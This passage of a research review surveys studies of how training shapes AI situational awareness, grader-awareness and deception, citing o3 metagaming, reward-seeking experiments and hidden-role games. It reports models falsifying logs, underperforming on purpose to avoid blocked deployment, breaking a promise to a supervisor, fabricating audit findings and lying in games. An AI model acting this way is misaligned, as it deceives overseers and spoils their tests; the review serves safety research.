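| Original assistant | 25.1 | 65.3 | 80.7 |
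| Documents trained directly into the assistant | 95.1 | 33.4 | 75.1 |
| Documents trained into the base model, then added | 98.1 | 44.5 | 77.6 |

Training the assistant directly taught it the new facts but halved its decisiveness, with a much smaller loss of capability. Arcadia Alignment's *your model organisms might be fried* reports similar losses in many narrowly fine-tuned models, most of which kept their general knowledge. Commenters on that work disputed how much can be inferred about a model's overall condition from such losses.

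Instruction tuning doesn't guarantee steady preferences either. When Nutter and colleagues post-trained the Qwen base model themselves, with 200,000 examples and no document training, it scored only 18 on decisiveness. Part of the gap from 65.3 may be due to weaker abilities, because their version also scored far lower on the capability tests.

Even good conduct and steady preferences can move in opposite directions. In a 120-billion-parameter assistant, adding the effect of documents about a set of intended values cut blackmail in a fictional scenario from 37% to 1.2% of runs, but also lowered decisiveness from 62 to 54.

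### A prompt or a different character

A base model can learn from a system prompt that it is playing an AI, who made it and who its users are. The prompt can probably also supply much of the self-description, if that is mostly general knowledge about assistants. But the Gemma base model failed the injection test even in a dialogue between "User" and "Assistant", so prompting didn't supply introspection. It is unclear whether a prompt could supply steady preferences. The base model was indifferent, but the coin-flip messages included nothing about what the Assistant likes.

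Changing the character removes some parts of it and leaves others. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen 3 32B the role of an economist and asked where it came from, its answer was that Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed the model away from the assistant end of the axis, its answer was that it had been born in São Paulo. Long conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI moved models in the same direction without deliberate interference.

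Introspection weakened more gradually. Gemma 3 still detected some injected concepts without false alarms when the researchers reversed or removed the dialogue roles, but it began reporting injections that hadn't happened when they presented the test as a story.

Gemma 3's preferences depend on the character it plays. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a simple predictor on the model's internal activity to estimate how much the assistant liked a task. They then told the model to play an evil character, whose preferences correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. The same predictor's estimates correlated at +0.24 with the evil character's preferences, so the two characters apparently represent liking in partly the same way. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences beneath all the characters,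 which one might expect if the network were an agent playing them.

### Planning and persuasion are not in the bundle

None of these experiments shows that training a persona improves planning or persuasion. Lu and colleagues come closest to testing whether a more stable persona affects other abilities. They kept models from drifting too far from the assistant persona, which cut harmful answers to role-playing attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores for instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics or emotional intelligence. The scores didn't rise much either, and none of the four tests measures the ability to make long plans or change people's opinions.

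Persona training is therefore better evidence for a jump within situational awareness than for a jump across all three capabilities. This fits the earlier finding that chat models beat their base models on situational awareness but not on general knowledge. If persona training's gain for planning and persuasion is close to 1, only situational awareness arrives earlier. Developers then have more time between its arrival and that of the other two, provided that situational awareness was going to come first anyway.

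That jump may shrink as more of the assistant's character comes from pretraining. Pretraining text now includes a great deal about earlier assistants, so a new base model may already have learned much of what the first chat models had to be taught about being an assistant. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse.

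## How reasoning about tests and graders grows during reinforcement learning

Pretraining and persona training can both teach a model that developers test and grade AI systems, but the model may hardly ever mention this while it works. Reinforcement learning seems to make models use this knowledge more. In 2026 several groups tracked models through training and counted how often the models' chains of thought mentioned tests, graders and monitors. Their results bear on the joint-release view's prediction that recognition of tests and reasoning about grading should both increase even when nobody trains for them.

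### Metagaming in o3

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a task. For example, a model is metagaming if it is told to fix a program, with no mention of grading, and considers whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work. The model doesn't need to decide whether it is in training, in a test or in real use, and its reasoning can be wrong. It may correctly infer that a test concerns its alignment, but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards obeying every instruction.

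Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied one stretch of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3. It aimed at capabilities, came before any safety training, and included no alignment tests, which check whether a model will lie, cheat or underperform on purpose when it has a reason to. Yet on such tests, the share of runs in which the model remarked that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On hard engineering tasks, which OpenAI uses to test capabilities, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense, measured by an automated monitor that reads chains of thought, rose on both kinds of test. More recent training runs at OpenAI have shown a similar increase.

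Longer chains of thought can't explain the rise in metagaming on one of the alignment tests, in which the model records values that exceed a required limit and has to choose between falsifying the log and accepting a penalty. Metagaming on this test rose steadily during training, while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant, both per run and per message. On other tests, longer reasoning may have contributed by leaving more room to mention everything.

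The model's reasoning also depended on the consequences of its score. In another test, the model learns that it is being evaluated and that a high score on a quiz will prevent its deployment. It reasoned about the evaluation more and more as training went on. The researchers found no such increase when they changed the rule so that a low score would prevent deployment. If the model had merely picked up a phrase from training text, the phrase would probably have become more common in both versions, since both prompts mention an evaluation.

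Later versions of the model also more often searched their working files for a program they assumed would grade them. They increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", which were rare at first, to refer to overseers outside the story. The researchers found these terms only by reading many transcripts, so a simple keyword search would have missed them.

### What later training did to it

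After o3's capability training, OpenAI gave it further training, including safety training, before releasing it. The table shows the percentage of runs with metagaming and with misaligned actions at the end of capability training and in the released model. A dash means Schoen and Nitishinskaya give no figure.

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| A programming task that nobody can complete | 62.1 → 58.3 | — |
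| A quiz where a high score prevents deployment | 23.5 → 54.5 | 1.7 → 10.8 |
| A log that the model can falsify | 54.9 → 2.7 | 95.2 → 0.7 |

An average over these three tests would mean very little. Safety training's apparent success on the log test has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to be honest for its own sake, or it may have learned to leave its thoughts about graders out of the chain of thought. The researchers could not yet tell which had happened. On the quiz, later training more than doubled the metagaming, and deliberate underperformance became more common.

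Metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. Manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled Codex conversations inside OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model had identified its setting as real use.

### Stage by stage in Olmo 3

OpenAI hasn't published o3's training data, so outsiders can't check whether it contained remarks like the ones the model later made, but they can check this for Olmo 3. Olmo 3 is worth checking because two releases of its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model differ only in that the later one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and it mentions being tested roughly twice as often.

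Researchers tracked this habit through Olmo's training with 444 prompts that ask for something harmful or try to trick the model into misbehaving. They took 100 from each of four safety benchmarks (Fortress, JailbreakBench, AdvBench and HarmfulQA) and 44 from AgentHarm, which covers the misuse of agents. They sampled eight responses to each prompt, or 3,552 per version of the model. A language model then judged whether each chain of thought explicitly mentioned the possibility that Olmo was being tested.

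At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the chains of thought reasoned about tests or graders. Instruction tuning raised the rate substantially, preference training cut it sharply, and reinforcement learning raised it again. Across ten versions saved during reinforcement learning, the rate grew about 1.5-fold on average and 2- to 2.5-fold on Fortress, which has the most realistic prompts. The pretraining figure is the least certain, because base models often fail to produce a chain of thought in the required format. Even the last base model produced one only 68% of the time.

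The rise during instruction tuning has a simple cause. DeepSeek's R1 had written the example answers, and on safety prompts they were full of such remarks. The researchers compared 6,735 safety prompts that appear in the data for both instruction tuning and preference training:

| Answers in the training data | Written by | Share that mention a possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for instruction tuning | DeepSeek's R1 | 21% |
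| Preferred answers in preference training | Qwen3-32B | 8% |
| Rejected answers in preference training | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.6% |

In this stage, Olmo was copying text. The fall during preference training is harder to explain. That method favours whatever distinguishes the better answer from the worse one, and here the better answers mentioned tests more often, so one would expect the rate to rise. The researchers suggest that the model moved towards the preferred answers, which mention tests less often than R1's do. This is plausible, but they had only one version of the model from after preference training, so they couldn't observe the change as it happened.

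Reinforcement learning supplies no example answers to copy, but here it started from a model that already had the habit of reasoning about tests and graders, and it may only have reinforced remarks that happened to occur in successful attempts. R1 had gone through a great deal of reinforcement learning before it wrote the examples Olmo learned from. Olmo may therefore have copied a habit that reinforcement learning had already strengthened in R1, but nobody traced where R1 got it.

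Among responses to the same Fortress prompt, those that mentioned a test were somewhat more likely to be refusals than those that didn't. This gap seemed to grow during reinforcement learning, but the measurements were noisy.

### Having a distinction and voicing it

All these counts are based on what models write. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention tests out of habit without recognising one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measured recognition and mention separately in six models with downloadable weights.

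The researchers used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activity between the two, which gave a direction running from "evaluator" to "user". They then checked whether a prompt's position along this direction could separate real conversations from benchmark questions. At each model's best layer, the AUROC was above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Benchmark questions also differ from real conversations in style, which may explain part of this separation.

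The Olmo 3 base model already made the distinction. Instruction tuning sharpened it, and later stages barely changed it. To see how often the models voiced such awareness, Heidari and colleagues sampled three answers to each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed any sign of it.

| Stage | Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters |
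|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Instruction tuning | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Preference training | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Reasoning training | 3.2 | 6.1 |

For the larger model, voiced awareness nearly doubled from instruction tuning to reasoning training, while the internal distinction barely changed. Preference training had reduced voiced awareness on harmful requests but didn't here, so a stage's effect depends on the prompts. The judge rated almost all of the 6.1% as weak or ambiguous signs. Clear cases were slightly more common in the base model, at about 0.5% against 0.1%, but the numbers are tiny and base models often write odd continuations.

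Across prompts, the internal signal barely predicted what a model wrote. The absolute rank correlation never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was no stronger than for a random direction. Yet steering models toward the "evaluator" side of the direction made them express more awareness, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The internal state can therefore influence a model's remarks, even though they don't reliably reveal it.

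Other evidence also suggests that models can be aware of a test or grader without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely voiced such awareness in its tests, but says they were probably sometimes aware without revealing it. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

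### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One way around this problem is to change what the model believes about graders and observe its behaviour, ignoring what it writes about them. If its behaviour follows the new belief, the belief was guiding it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader prefers. This differs from metagaming, since a model can reason at length about a grader and then ignore the grader's preferences.

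Their method has three steps.

1. A language model writes thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set, about 9,200 documents, by ordinary next-token prediction. The documents describe what graders and users prefer but never show an AI acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.
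3. Both copies do the same tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences, and the researchers compare what they do.

If r₁ is the rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it and the rival opposes it, and r₂ is the rate when they swap sides, the grader's pull is

Δ = ln[r₁/(1 − r₁)] − ln[r₂/(1 − r₂)].

A positive value means the model favors the grader over the rival. The rival is necessary because a helpful model that learned only about the grader's preference might assume that users share it. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model might not believe them if they appeared there, or might think they were part of a test.

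The method was tested on three models, each trained to please a known party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four versions of o3 saved during its capability training. They used 14 sets of coding tasks and three style choices that don't affect whether a program is correct. The latest version favored the grader's preference more strongly than the earliest did, whether that preference conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When two of those alternatives conflicted with each other instead, the model's choices changed much less between versions. The increase in favoring the grader was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on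 longer tasks with tools.

In a higher-stakes test, the model can get permission to finish a programming task only by promising a supervisor that it will never use the tool it needs. The latest version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks. For the earliest version, the rates were 40% and 24%. By the formula above, the grader's pull rose from about 0.7 in the earliest version to 4.2 in the latest. The log-falsification test gave a similar result.

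Longer reasoning doesn't explain the growth in coding style, because the latest version sided with the grader more than the earliest did even in runs of similar length. The latest version also recalled the documents more often. The growth remained when the researchers counted only runs in which a model recalled them correctly, but on most sets of tasks this left very few runs from the earliest version.

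The increase in reward-seeking wasn't visible in the transcripts. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the earliest and latest versions of the model both reasoned explicitly about satisfying a grader in about 30% of transcripts. When the researchers stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt, the grader's influence mostly didn't grow, and it often shrank. They think the latest version was more inclined to treat the stated conflict as a test and to wonder what the tester wanted. It had also become worse at following instructions in general, which may explain part of the result. The researchers discount the prompt-based measurement partly because it contradicts both their expectations and the document-based measurement. The evidence for growing reward-seeking therefore comes from one method and one training run.

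### The dispute over the transcripts

One critic of the concept of metagaming objects that only a prompt's author knows what the task includes. Someone who sets an exercise and plans to mark it may want the model to think about the marking, while someone else could write the same words and consider such thoughts out of bounds. To find out which applies, the model has to reason about the author's intentions, which already counts as metagaming. In one published transcript, o3 answers a question from the Situational Awareness Dataset about whether a passage is part of developers' oversight of the model, and tries at length to recall where the question came from. The critic finds it strange to treat this as unexpected when the question invites it.

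In reply, one of the researchers agreed that the concept is loose and needs improving, but said many cases are clear, such as when a model decides not to cheat because a monitor might be watching, even though the task never mentioned one. The transcript was meant to show how tangled the reasoning can get. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had also written that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and they had looked for a broadly malicious character in the model and found none.

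The critic also argued that, in their experience, models that cheat aggressively in tests seem to give honest help with ordinary programming. The models may have learned to behave one way in episodes that look graded, with a set task and a score at the end, and another way in open-ended conversation. The researcher replied that one person's experience is weak evidence and that other users regularly see models cheat on everyday coding tasks. Giving a model the same task with and without a visible score would be a fair test of whether it behaves differently when graded, but so far the evidence that models do is mostly anecdotal.

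The critic and Højmark and colleagues agree on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. The critic distinguishes reflexes, such as a stock phrase that a model keeps using after the user objects, from flexible pursuit of a reward, which changes when the evidence about the grader changes. The promise-breaking experiment shows flexible pursuit, and the critic accepts that models adapt to what they think a grader will reward. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model shows on a particular kind of task and don't claim that it governs everything the model does.

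### A habit more than a new ability

o3's remarks about alignment tests became ten times as common, but its ability to tell tests from real use, when asked about transcripts afterwards, did not significantly improve. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that its propensity changed, rather than its capability. This fits the results from Olmo 3, where the distinction already existed in the base model and reinforcement learning did little to sharpen it. The joint-release view was half right, because metagaming grew without anyone training for it but test recognition did not significantly improve. The compute-equivalent gain for test recognition may have been close to 1.

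Copied text accounts for much of Olmo 3's habit of reasoning about tests and graders, and it could account for o3's first 2%. It is a poor explanation for the rest of o3's rise, because copying wouldn't make a model's phrasing depend on whether a high score has bad consequences, or make the model break promises based on what it believes about its grader. Reinforcement learning more probably taught o3 to use knowledge it already had. These experiments don't test why varied training favours such habits.

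A model can spoil a safety test by starting to act on its suspicions that it is being tested, just as it can by becoming able to form those suspicions. A developer who tracked only how well o3 could recognise tests would have seen almost no change during this training.

It is harder to say whether reasoning about tests and graders grew in step with skill at ordinary tasks, because neither study of o3 also reports task scores for each version. Olmo 3 allows a rough comparison. Three extra weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled its talk of tests and raised its scores on competition mathematics and following precise instructions. But earlier preference training had also raised its mathematics score, while its talk of tests on harmful requests fell sharply.

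## Whether agent training environments teach several skills jointly

AI labs now do much of their reinforcement learning in environments where a model has to take actions as well as give answers. Epoch AI calls these environments central to frontier training and cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year. A single task can require planning, tool use and some understanding of how the environment works, so agent training could plausibly improve several capabilities at once.

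### One episode, one reward

Take a hotel booking program that undercharges some guests. The model has to repair it, using commands that search files, edit them and run code. An episode might go like this:

1. The model reads the complaint. A guest who arrived on 28 February 2028 and left on 1 March paid for one night instead of two.
2. It makes a plan: find the calculation, confirm the cause, fix it, run the tests.
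3. It searches the files and finds a function that gives every February 28 days.
4. It predicts that the same stay in 2027, which isn't a leap year, will come out right. It runs both years, and the prediction holds.
5. It rewrites the function. A test of the invoices now fails, because the invoice code contained its own correction for leap years. The model removes that correction and the tests pass.
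6. It submits the work. Hidden tests run, and the reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes several attempts at the same task and compares them. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, and the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the attempt's advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ.

With two successes in eight attempts, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in a success and lowers the probability of everything it wrote in a failure. Within each attempt, the plan, the search, the prediction and the edit all get the same advantage, as does a pointless comment in the code, so one reward affects several skills along with irrelevant text.

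Only comparing attempts can separate useful behavior from useless behavior. If the pointless comment appears in one of the two successes and three of the six failures, the pushes for and against it cancel. If a plan appears in both successes and three of the failures, the pushes add up to 1.73, and planning becomes more common. But if every successful attempt contains both a plan and a prediction, the reward gives no way to tell which of them helped.

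*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), lists eight kinds of environment: program repair, graphical interfaces, online research, physical or simulated bodies, games, collections of tools, specialised professional fields, and mixtures of these. All eight fit the same formal description, in which the environment has a hidden state, the agent's actions change that state, and the agent sees only part of the result. In the hotel example, the state is the whole set of files, and the model sees whatever its commands print.

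### Habits that travel with success

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an equation for how such habits spread. Let s be a score for how strongly an attempt shows some trait, and T the average of s over everything the model might write. Let ω be the factor by which one training update changes an attempt's probability. Then

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs].

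The second term covers changes in the score itself, and it is zero for any trait that an observer can determine from the text. The remaining term is a covariance, so a trait spreads if training makes the attempts that show it more likely. This decomposition is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

For example, suppose a model plans first in 40% of its attempts, and an update makes those attempts 20% more likely on average. The covariance is 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.4, or 0.08, so the share of attempts that start with planning rises to 48%. The calculation is the same whether planning caused the successes or only accompanied them.

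In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues gave some answers a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when it happened to go with good answers and less common when it went with bad ones.

They then trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggestion from "another person", and the reward depended only on the correct answer. Models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. This is a clear case of harm from a harmless-looking reward, but "hitchhiking" is a slightly inaccurate word for it. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, so following it was a shortcut to reward during training.

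### Whether an agent has to model its environment

An agent that gets good enough at planning and tool use may also have to learn a model of its environment. Richens and colleagues prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Their theorem covers any agent that stays within a fixed margin of the best possible agent's performance (a regret bound) on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals. Such an agent must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and an observer can recover that model from the agent's choices alone.

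The recovery works roughly like a betting game. An agent is given a command that sometimes fails and must choose between two goals, making the command succeed more than k times in 100 runs or making it succeed at most k times. A good agent picks whichever is more likely. As k rises, it eventually switches from the first goal to the second. If it switches at around 70, it is acting as though the command works 70% of the time, whether or not it represents that number.

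If the agent can achieve every goal of depth n, where depth measures how far ahead the goal requires it to reason, the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Quadrupling the depth therefore halves the error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, as an AI model does when repairing a program. The new result also needs far fewer goals, and the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n. Ignoring constants, the error at a depth of 100 is about 0.05, compared with 0.1 for the original result.

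According to a theorem by Richens and colleagues, an agent can't keep getting better, or take on more complex goals, without an increasingly accurate model of its environment. This is a stronger argument for joint improvement than any correlation between test scores. But the theorem applies to agents that already perform well across many goals. It doesn't show that training on one kind of task will produce such an agent, and current agents fail at many long tasks.

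The theorem also guarantees less than the phrase "world model" suggests. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use the term for everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that some count an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) as containing one. The theorem guarantees only that the information is in the policy. An agent could satisfy it without being able to describe its environment or knowing that the environment is a test.

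By contrast, experiments with a narrower goal raised reward without improving the models' probability estimates. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) trained models on games in which a familiar tool, a key, usually works, but the evidence sometimes favours switching to a hammer. The reward depended only on the outcome. On new problems, training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible player. But the models' implied beliefs moved away from the correct ones, in whatever direction increased reward.

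The two results are compatible. A player that only has to choose between a key and a hammer will make the same choice whether it thinks the key has a 60% or a 95% chance of working, so the reward never corrects a wrong estimate. The theorem avoids this problem by requiring success on many different goals, each of which exposes a different error. A training mix with many goals per environment should therefore teach more about how the environment works than a mix with one.

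The problem is worse in rare situations. When the hammer was seldom needed, the models hardly ever tried it, so training had almost no successes with it to reinforce and kept rewarding the key. The base models already gave the hammer little probability, and reinforcement learning reduced that probability by between a quarter and a half. Similarly, an agent trained on hotel software that nearly always fails for ordinary reasons could become less likely to consider an unusual cause.

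### How far the skills carry

The largest recent experiment on transfer is about tool use. In *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*, Toshev (2026) trained 849 models of four sizes on program-generated environments containing 458,752 tasks in all. The program controlled the number of tasks and the variety of tools and of the databases behind them. Expanding the data with new tools and databases helped more than adding tasks, and more complex data brought larger gains. On all four benchmarks, agents trained on the resulting mixture beat those trained on earlier collections of environments.

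The tasks take many steps, so these agents probably got better at planning as well as at calling tools, but the benchmarks score the two together. Toshev doesn't test whether the agents could solve a planning problem without tools. None of this work runs the direct experiment of training a model on program repair and then testing it on something like block-stacking puzzles or travel plans. The nearest results are about combining skills, such as the string-function training that improved a model's play at Countdown.

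Reward does not always favour the skill that an environment seems designed to teach. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), small models learned to answer questions with a search tool under three different rewards. One rewarded only exact answers. The other two gave partial credit for overlapping words, and one of these also rewarded the right format. In the longest runs, both partial-credit rewards rose while the models made fewer tool calls, whereas tool use stayed high when only exact answers were rewarded. The models that searched less still improved. Partial credit for overlap alone produced the best score of those runs, 35.2% exact answers, compared with 9.2% for the untrained model. Perhaps the models learned to search more efficiently, or to rely on what they remembered. Either way, counting tool calls would have wrongly suggested that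 the models were getting worse.

*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), an experiment at Anthropic, found a broader kind of transfer. Rosu and Wang trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. A hidden instruction gave each target model its behaviour, which Haiku had to uncover over a long conversation. A judge compared pairs of investigations and rewarded the better one. The trained Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, ahead of the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 at 68.0. Haiku's skill carried over to a different scaffold and to harder targets that had acquired their behaviour through fine-tuning.

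The realism of Haiku's test scenarios also rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's score, although no part of the reward measured realism separately. The judge may have given realistic investigations higher scores without being instructed to. When training included no innocent targets, the auditor raised too many false alarms, so Rosu and Wang made half of each training batch innocent in their best version. That version judged innocent targets correctly more than 99% of the time.

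### Why variety favours general habits

Toshev's result that variety matters more than volume has a theoretical counterpart. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the pressures making a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Researchers can use it to test explanations they had mostly argued about in words. The framework predicts that, with compute held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

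If 100,000 training attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can be reinforced at most 100 times, while a habit that works in all of them can be reinforced up to 100,000 times. This favors planning, but it also favors the habit of working out what the grader rewards.

Varied environments alone may not be enough to teach a general habit. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, a general habit such as seeking reward takes over in a single environment if it starts out earning more reward than the local trick and the trick doesn't improve too quickly, or if the habit improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments helps the habit further if skill at it carries over between them at least as well as the tricks do. The model assumes that getting better at the task never helps the reward-seeker, which its author thinks is probably unrealistic.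 A commenter adds that arithmetic also generalises well but has nothing to do with seeking reward.

A model's starting habits also affect what it learns. Geodesic, a research group that studies how earlier training shapes the outcome of reinforcement learning, calls this effect "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Two models could train in the same varied environments and develop different general habits, with one planning carefully and the other studying the grader.

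There is still little evidence that reward-seeking in particular grows. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the contrastive document method on Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning and did not find the growth seen in o3. This was a small project by one person, and Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3. It also doesn't directly test the prediction about variety, which would require giving the same model the same amount of training in few environments and in many.

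### Which skills share a reward

Planning, tool use and predicting what an action will do are most likely to improve together in these environments, because nearly every long task rewards all three in the same attempt. They don't necessarily improve equally. The search agents improved while using their tool less, and the key-and-hammer players made better choices without getting better at predicting what their actions would do.

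Situational awareness only partly belongs to this group. The hidden tests in the hotel example are part of the environment, and a model that can predict what they check will pass them more often. Training that rewards modeling the environment therefore also rewards modeling the grader, which is consistent with the growth of metagaming in o3. But a model can have complete information about how a grader works and still have none about whether anyone outside the test depends on its code.

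Persuasion is mostly absent, because the agent in a typical environment doesn't need to persuade anyone. Li and colleagues judge existing environments poorly suited to settings with more than one agent. The auditing environment includes a conversation partner, but the auditor has to draw information out of this target, not change its beliefs. The auditor did have to convince the judge. Under the first two rewards Rosu and Wang tried, which scored each investigation by itself, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. As with rubric rewards, the training gave the model practice at winning a judge's approval, but Rosu and Wang didn't test whether it would also persuade people.

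A developer could train persuasion more directly by having an agent talk to a model that plays a hesitant customer or a sceptical voter. This would avoid the cost of human conversations. But the agent could become very good at persuading models long before it got any better at persuading people, because even meaningless padding can sway models.

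## How reasoning models play games of strategy and deception

Agent training environments rarely contain anyone to persuade, but many games do. In a hidden-role game such as Among Us, most players share a goal and a few secretly work against it. A saboteur has to plan when to strike, guess what the others have seen, lie about where it was and persuade them to vote out an innocent player. The others have to notice the lies and convince one another. Reasoning models and ordinary chat models can play by the same rules, and researchers can check what the players say against the game's record. *Lies We Can See* (2026) points out that Among Us has separate phases for action and discussion, so players can deceive through actions as well as words.

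A model's result in a game of deception depends on both its capability (how well it deceives when it tries) and its propensity (how often it tries). Reasoning training could change either one. Models may also lie more often in a game than elsewhere, because they were probably trained on text that describes the game and treats lying as part of it.

### Separate ratings for deceiving and detecting

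*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) had 18 models play 2,054 text-based games. Each game had five crewmates and two impostors. Crewmates win by finishing their tasks or voting out the impostors, and impostors win by killing enough crewmates or lasting until time runs out. The models got the rules but no examples of how to deceive.

Each model had two Elo ratings, one as an impostor and one as a crewmate. Elo ratings come from chess and predict the result of a match from the difference between the players' ratings. An impostor's expected chance of winning is

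E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R_i)/400)),

where R_i is the impostor's rating and R_c is the average rating of the crewmates. An impostor rated 100 points above the crew should win 64% of the time. After each game its rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so this impostor would gain about 12 points by winning and lose about 20 by losing.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1 had much higher deception ratings than other models. Smaller models and models without reasoning detected deception about as well as frontier models did. Newer models were better at deceiving than older ones but no better at detecting deception.

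The rating method may account for part of this difference. Impostors play in teams of two and crewmates in teams of five, so a very good player raises its team's average skill by half of its own advantage as an impostor but by only a fifth as a crewmate. This makes real differences in detection harder to see. Crewmates can also win by finishing their tasks without detecting anyone.

In another of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, one model played all the impostors and one played all the crewmates, which avoids the teammate problem. In 400 games with Llama 3.3 and Microsoft's much smaller Phi-4, Llama was the better impostor and Phi-4 the better crewmate. This suggests that one model can be better than another at one of the two skills and worse at the other. It doesn't show that reasoning training causes such a difference, because neither is a reasoning model.

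The deception rating also depends on how willing a model is to lie. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes games in which researchers pushed Llama 3.3's internal activity towards honesty while it played the impostors. The impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5%, with no measurable loss of capability. A model that could lie well, but that safety training had made reluctant to, would also get a low deception rating. The reasoning models could therefore have scored higher partly because they were more willing to lie.

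### Letting players choose whether to deceive

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) separately measured willingness to deceive by letting players choose their role. Five players go on three missions, and before each one, every player secretly decides whether to cooperate or defect. Defectors earn a bonus for sabotage unless the cooperators identify one of them. The study included over 1,000 games with 12 models in ten settings, including a fantasy quest, a hospital and an insurance company.

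The models varied widely in their willingness to cooperate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to cooperate 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 20%. Yet Claude was the most successful saboteur when it defected, and Gemini was the most accurate at identifying defectors. Across the 12 models, those better at identifying defectors also tended to be better at sabotage, the opposite of what Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found.

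Claude's result as a saboteur comes from an unusual sample. About nine in ten of its defections were in two settings, the fantasy quest and a criminal gang. The gang setting reverses the usual roles, so defecting there seems to mean working with the police.

The games also included Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's answers. This allows a rough comparison of related models with and without reasoning. The last column gives TrueSkill, a rating similar to Elo that works for games with several players.

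| Model | Chose to cooperate | Overall skill rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 69% | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 76% | 23.2 |
| Llama trained to imitate R1 | 89% | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 78% | 27.2 |
| Qwen trained to imitate R1 | 72% | 24.1 |

Imitating R1 seems to have made Llama more cooperative and Qwen slightly less so. Qwen's rating fell. Llama's rating rose above Llama 3.3's but only matched that of the older Llama 3.1, so the gain was about as large as the difference between those two ordinary versions. These results suggest that learning to reason doesn't consistently improve play. But these models learned by imitation, and reinforcement learning might have a different effect.

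### Working out who is lying

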